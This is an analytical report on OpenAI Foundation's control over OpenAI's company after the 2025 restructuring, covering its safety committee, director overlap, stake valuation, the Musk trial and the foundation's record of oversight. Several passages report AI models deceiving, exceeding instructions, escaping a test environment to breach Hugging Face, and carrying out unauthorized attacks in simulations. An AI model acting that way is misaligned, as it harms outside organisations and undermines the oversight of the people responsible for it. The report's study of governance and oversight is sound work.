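The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and a contract between the foundation and the company must give that committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own standards for acceptable risk. It therefore does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it also does not have to replace the company's directors before it can intervene.

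The company's charter reinforces this by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An ordinary public benefit corporation has to balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. Suppose a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost $5 billion in revenue. OpenAI's directors may not count the $5 billion as a reason against the delay, including the part that would belong to the foundation.

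The rule may be easier to get around than it looks, because OpenAI describes commercial success as a way to carry out its mission. In his letter to employees, Altman called serving ChatGPT's users "one of the most direct fulfillments of our mission we can imagine". A director who believes this could argue that a delay harms the mission by keeping a useful product from people, or by leaving the foundation with less to spend on curing diseases. Either argument would let the director take lost revenue into account despite the rule. A court might reject the argument about the foundation's spending if a director relied on it alone, but it would find the argument about users harder to dismiss.

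The rule's scope is also uncertain. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". A September 2024 document sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain called for its release in November 2025.

### Seven directors with two jobs

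When the restructuring closed, the foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. That committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This should keep him well informed without making him responsible for the company's results.

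The agreements gave the foundation one year to move a second director off the company's board. With eight directors, six would still sit on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen gave a Danish parent a point for having no more than two shared directors, so OpenAI, with six, would not earn it.

Because so many directors sit on both boards, the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the company's directors is largely a power to dismiss its own members. These shared directors have to approve a product on the company's behalf and then judge it again on the charity's. California requires them to take annual training on these separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The training may help directors who are confused about their role, but not those who have already committed to a launch.

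The foundation is subject to stronger enforcement than most American charities. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a serious reduction in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review these plans at the foundation's expense. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers of the company four times a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over it.

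A judge could enforce duties this specific, but the notice requirement covers only changes to the structure, not a decision to allow the release of a worrying model.

### What the nonprofit lost

| Subject | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit, including its management | Shareholders | The foundation appoints the directors |
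| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Power to halt a model | Yes | No | Yes, through the committee |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Control over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No | Only through safety decisions and board appointments |

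The mission's loss of priority outside safety matters could be important, because a company can work against its mission without releasing a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying. OpenAI Group's directors could weigh the mission against shareholders' interests when deciding whether to campaign against a law that would make AI safer but less profitable. The foundation could still replace the directors, but they would no longer be required to put the mission first.

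The foundation can also no longer simply withhold AGI from the market. Transformer reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if they reach human-level intelligence. The committee could still halt a release if it thought the model unsafe, but not merely because the foundation thought nobody should sell AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project. This commitment survives in a weaker form. The company has to adopt the charter's principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the commitment is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. Keeping the commitment would mean letting a competitor take the lead, so it would probably cost shareholders more than halting any release.

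### Was 26% a fair price?

In exchange for its rights to profits above the caps, the foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of a company valued at roughly $500 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. The warrant pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation could receive.

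In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the foundation gave up at least $250 billion. He cites an earlier estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the caps on investors' profits would have let them take about $272 billion in total. The nonprofit was entitled to everything above that. If the company was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's claim was worth at least $228 billion, or 46%. The claim was worth more if that valuation reflected a small chance of enormous profits, because nearly all of those would have gone to the nonprofit.

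| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Close to nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |

These sums hold only if Levine's estimate is right and investors are paid first. They leave out the warrant. They also leave out the money OpenAI raised after he made the estimate, which would have increased the amount investors could take. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low. The $500 billion price may also have depended on removing the caps, because investors who expected the caps to stay would have paid less. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on old ones. That seems right, though old investors with enough leverage might have refused to let new ones have better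 terms.

The bargain did give the foundation money sooner and more reliably. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in the company's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If OpenAI ended up worth $200 billion, the foundation would be much better off than under the caps.

Outsiders cannot settle whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit without knowing the terms of the caps and the warrant. OpenAI's board approved the deal unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of the deal, write that no independent appraiser confirmed its fairness. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, but its announcement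 gave no valuation. The foundation may well have sold too cheaply. If so, its smaller stake at least leaves it with less to lose by restraining the company.

### What a veto would cost the foundation

At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

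A 26% stake worth $140.2 billion implies a company worth about $539 billion. If the committee halted a model and this cut the company's value by 2%, shareholders would lose $10.8 billion, including $2.8 billion for the foundation. If the foundation thinks a dollar of grants does as much good as a dollar of harm does damage (v = 1), it should halt the model when the expected harm exceeds $2.8 billion. For a model that might cause $500 billion of damage, the threshold is a probability of roughly one in 180. Few people would call that a high bar for a catastrophe, but a director could defend an estimate of one in 300, which is too low to justify a halt.

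The foundation could also easily bear a $2.8 billion loss for now, since it would still have more than $160 billion. The loss equals 68 years of grants at the 2025 rate. But TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, and at that pace the loss equals about two years of grants. As with the Hershey school, money that a charity cannot yet spend should count for less, which lowers *v* and therefore the bar. A director who expects the foundation to eventually spend all of it well would disagree.

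The foundation has more money to lose as the company's value grows. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the spring of 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). New share issues had by then reduced the foundation's stake to roughly 22.5%. A 2% loss on that stake would cost the foundation about $3.8 billion.

The warrant makes delay even more expensive. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's deadline could lead the foundation to prefer speed. If OpenAI's shares rose by 20% a year, they would reach 15.4 times their original price after 15 years. If a pause removed one year of growth, they would reach only 12.8 times that price. The shares would be worth 17% less, but the warrant pays on the excess over ten times the original price, and that excess would fall by almost half.

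OpenAI regards the foundation's stake as a strength. Taylor argues that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy, which begins with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. OpenAI also says the structure makes "mission and commercial success advance together". That is true of products that are both useful and safe, which may be most of them. Restraint is needed for the rest, and there the same stake gives the foundation a reason to let the company go ahead.

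Critics also say the stake could distort the foundation's grants. Not For Private Gain suggests that the foundation might avoid paying for research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's models, or favour training schemes that teach people to use ChatGPT. Mowshowitz considers the new control rights fairly strong on paper, but he expects everyone with money in the company to keep pushing against the nonprofit's control. He also thinks a parent that gives up financial rights tends to lose control rights later.

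### Selling the shares but keeping control

Unlike the Hershey trust, the OpenAI Foundation can sell its financial stake without losing control of the company. Its control comes from the Class N shares, so, as Aguilar and Bracy observe, it could sell its ordinary shares at any time and still choose the company's directors. If it gave up the warrant too, *s* would be zero, and the foundation could halt a model without losing money. It could also fund its grants from diversified investments instead of depending on one AI company.

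Selling $140 billion of shares in a private company would take years, although a stock market listing would make it easier. The foundation would also lose some protection, because its ordinary shares help it block a two-thirds vote to remove directors. Without them, Microsoft and other investors could remove up to a third of the board each year if they agreed, and the foundation would have to keep appointing replacements. A sale would not reduce the kind of pressure from employees and investors that defeated the board in 2023, but it would remove one motive for giving in to it. OpenAI says it plans instead for the foundation to become the company's largest long-term beneficiary.

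### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in federal court. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control of the company and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that after three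 weeks of testimony the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May.

The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk said the next day that he would appeal, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). An appeal may be difficult because when he should have known enough to sue is a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). There was no news of an appeal ruling by early December 2026.

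The verdict helps OpenAI against Musk, but it does not establish that the foundation's directors have done their duty. It also does not bind the two attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. Bonta's promise not to oppose the restructuring depends on OpenAI having told his office the truth. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that his office had confirmed, in response to their public records request, that it was still investigating the company.

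## Has the OpenAI Foundation used its power over the company?

The OpenAI Foundation has used its power to delay the company's models at least twice. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified during the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony from the court transcript.

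There is no comparable public evidence for the parents of Novo Nordisk, Bosch or Thyssenkrupp. But the evidence from OpenAI doesn't show that the foundation would stop something very profitable, because outsiders don't know how much the delays cost.

### Two requests for delay

In the published extract from his testimony, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, when, why, or for how long. The timing matters because the committee predates the 2025 restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported Kolter's view that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If both delays came before October 2025, they are evidence about a nonprofit with a small ordinary stake rather than a foundation that owned a quarter of the company.

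Suppose a two-week delay reduced the company's value by $200 million. With a stake of 22.5%, the foundation would lose $45 million, about as much as it gave away in 2025. If a longer delay let a competitor win large customers and reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.25 billion. Kolter's words could describe either delay, but only the second would be an impressive use of the foundation's power.

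The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, may have wanted more time themselves, or may not have minded a short wait. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it met fierce resistance and he was reinstated. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would issue an order if managers refused a request.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A manager who expects Kolter to ask for more data will probably collect it in advance, and may quietly drop a model that would not satisfy him.

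### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

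The decision probably hurt OpenAI. It became public the day before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it lost time but not the whole investment.

The decision looks like restraint, but it is evidence about the foundation only if the foundation took part in it. Jackson calls it OpenAI's "seemingly unilateral decision", cites Jain and describes no role for the committee. The company's procedures also make it likely that managers decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates makes the final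 decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. If managers reject a model themselves, the committee has no release to veto.

The committee may have advised OpenAI's managers to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or the managers may have expected it to object if they didn't. But they also had their own reasons to shelve the model after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had targeted outside organisations. Unless Kolter or the company says more, the decision is evidence that OpenAI's managers can restrain themselves, but hardly any evidence that the parent can restrain them.

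In August, OpenAI expanded its testing of GPT-6 Astra and paused some internal work because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this earlier slowdown, too, as the company's own step.

The committee has also let models through, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. The framework specified no safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached Critical. When Not For Private Gain wrote its September report, OpenAI had announced an update but not published it.

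OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation and monitoring, and tests in which the new model stayed within its instructions better than its predecessor. But it also acknowledges that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported later that month that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

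The overview does not state whether the committee approved the release. If the committee has the right of approval that the attorneys general secured, it presumably agreed, or at least chose not to object. That decision may have been sensible, given the new safeguards. But two delays are hard to judge without knowing what else the committee reviewed and what it thought of the evidence.

### What did the committee know in July?

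In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, and the company had resumed testing after a partial fix. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the warnings or whether it had any say in resuming the tests. The committee's only publicly known role in the affair is overseeing OpenAI's investigation, which the company announced after the breach.

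The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but that would not have helped because the harm came from internal testing. The 2025 agreements also let the committee oversee safety practices while models are in development, so it could have demanded better containment. But it would first have had to know that the containment was failing, and OpenAI itself took a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack.

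Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Meta has no nonprofit parent. If the foundation were making OpenAI more careful, OpenAI should have had fewer or milder incidents than its competitors, just as Novo Nordisk's insulin prices should have risen more slowly. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the worst of these incidents. There are too few incidents to compare the companies reliably, but they give no sign that the foundation made a difference.

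### The critics' reading and OpenAI's

Not For Private Gain concludes that the foundation may not be supervising the company as closely as the agreements were meant to ensure, and may lack the staff and access to do so. The group opposed the restructuring, so it is not a neutral source, but it credits OpenAI for the two delays and acknowledges that much of the relevant information is secret. It reviewed twenty of OpenAI's commitments and found the following as of September 2026.

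| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The foundation still holds its special shares; the committee can delay models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with attorneys general; training for shared directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; giving the foundation enough staff; a majority of independent directors at the company |
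| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Too early to tell | 2 | A second director who serves only the foundation; an annual report on the mission |

The eight "presumed" ratings mostly mean that nobody has found a breach. The charge about safety decisions is also an inference. A serious incident shows that somebody made a bad decision, but a director who cared only about the mission could have made it through ignorance or misplaced confidence. To show a breach of the rule, the critics would need evidence that directors had considered shareholders' financial interests when making the decision.

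OpenAI gives a more favourable account. The OpenAI Foundation says that the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", and that the foundation is stronger when its board includes people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Managers could add that they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being forced to.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's written policies. In May 2026 the company supplemented its Preparedness Framework with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The critics call the new document a watered-down version of the older one. For example, it mostly covers models released to the public and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI replies in effect that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new framework applies the parts relevant to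 specific laws.

Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI can keep a demanding policy and a narrower one, but California can penalise it only for breaking the narrower one. Unless the committee objects, OpenAI can rewrite the commitments that appear only in the demanding policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The committee does not seem to have insisted on keeping that older policy up to date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but the April 2025 version was still in force 17 months later and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

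### Power

On paper, the foundation passes this test comfortably. It still chooses the company's directors, and its committee can stop a model.

The limits of the committee's power are still unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what counts as a safety or security decision. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If managers considered the Pentagon contract an ordinary commercial matter, they may never have shown it to the committee.

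The committee is also part of the foundation's board, which presumably chooses the committee's members. If the committee halted an important product, directors who disagreed might be able to replace those members before the next decision. The company also still needs its employees, who defeated a board with full legal power in 2023, so a halt would be much easier to enforce if the company's safety staff supported it.

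### Motive

The foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and most of the people who vote on the foundation's behalf also help run the company. When the critics wrote their report, Kolter was still the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board.

In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. The critics note that both banks are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. That might make the two men want new models sooner, though a bank also has good reason to want models that won't attack its systems.

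On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a director with a very different background. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later worked for the American government on testing advanced models. He also joined the safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the company's board too, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. OpenAI therefore seems to have met its late-October deadline for a second director who serves only the foundation, although the announcement does not give this as the purpose.

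Christiano probably has a stronger motive for restraint than most directors. On the day of his appointment, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He is therefore more likely than a banker to think a catastrophe probable enough to justify an expensive halt.

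But Christiano has one vote, and several of his fellow directors are also responsible for the company's commercial results. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation described the charity and the company as tied together "at the ankles", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

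The same article reports that critics contrast OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which they believe has a fully independent board. That comparison was already out of date in January 2026, because the foundation's chair had joined Novo Nordisk's board in November 2025, though OpenAI's two boards overlap much more.

### Information

Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings, and both have the training to understand a technical warning. Few parent organizations have had directors as qualified to judge their company's most dangerous product. But the committee's directors are part-time, and the July incident suggests the important warnings may appear in engineers' logs long before anyone mentions them at a board meeting.

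Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and the ones it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. The company has to provide the foundation with free staff and resources, but the agreement that sets this out is secret. The staff it lends may be good, but they might hesitate to contradict the managers they will return to.

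Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Keeping the research in the company makes sense because the models are there. But if the company also ensures its own safety, the committee has to judge managers largely on evidence those managers supply.

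Some of that evidence may have weakened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, the committee depends on how the company chooses to staff and organise such a team.

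Outside assessors could reduce this dependence. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The committee would learn most from these assessors if it could set their questions and read their findings before managers edited them, but it is unclear whether it can do either.

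### Enforcement

California's attorney general has more information about the OpenAI Foundation than most state officials have about any charity. The foundation's leaders must meet regularly with his office. Aguilar and Bracy report that the office is investigating OpenAI, but they do not say what the investigation covers. Not For Private Gain had no details of the meetings, and its review mentions no action by California or Delaware to enforce the 2025 terms.

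Florida's attorney general has gone further and sued OpenAI, claiming that it has not done enough to protect minors. But that case is about the company's products, not whether the foundation's directors neglected their duty to the charity.

An annual report on the company's progress towards its mission was supposed to give the public evidence. This was a real concession, since Delaware law doesn't require as much. OpenAI had published no report by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. A delay of a few weeks matters little if the report eventually shows what the committee did. The critics want it to cover when the committee delayed a model, what the committee knew before the July incident and how directors on both boards handle conflicts.

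OpenAI could describe the two delays without revealing trade secrets. It would only need to give the length of each, the type of risk and the committee's reason. That would also help the attorneys general, who must otherwise rely on private meetings with people who have good reason to present the committee as effective. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

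### What a listing would change

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to go public, according to Aguilar and Bracy, and in July 2026 it was considering a listing as soon as 2027. They say it would be the first company controlled by an American public charity to go public, at a valuation of perhaps $1 trillion. Their coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses how the foundation's control could affect investors.

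The coalition argues for disclosure for the sake of investors, but it would help the public too. Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders a detailed account of its trust's powers. If OpenAI had to explain the committee's right of approval to investors, people who fear its models could also read the explanation. Investors who bought shares after reading it would find it harder to complain if the committee later used its veto.

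If the committee halted a model after the listing, researchers could estimate C, the cost of restraint, by comparing daily changes in the company's share price with the market's, as Klick and Sitkoff did for Hershey. Directors would see the price change within hours, and employees with shares would see their savings fall.

A listing would also make it easier for the foundation to sell its ordinary shares. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Aguilar and Bracy's coalition planned in January to press the foundation to diversify, because a fall in AI valuations could wipe out much of its wealth. But the foundation might want to wait for a higher price, and would then have a strong interest in keeping the company's shares rising until it sold.

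The listing could weaken the foundation's control if OpenAI changed the share classes or the contract with the committee to satisfy investors. California's attorney general would get advance notice of any serious reduction in the special shares' rights and could object. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the special shares' powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain after the listing. If the prospectus left the committee's rights vague, managers could more easily argue that a disputed launch was their decision to make.
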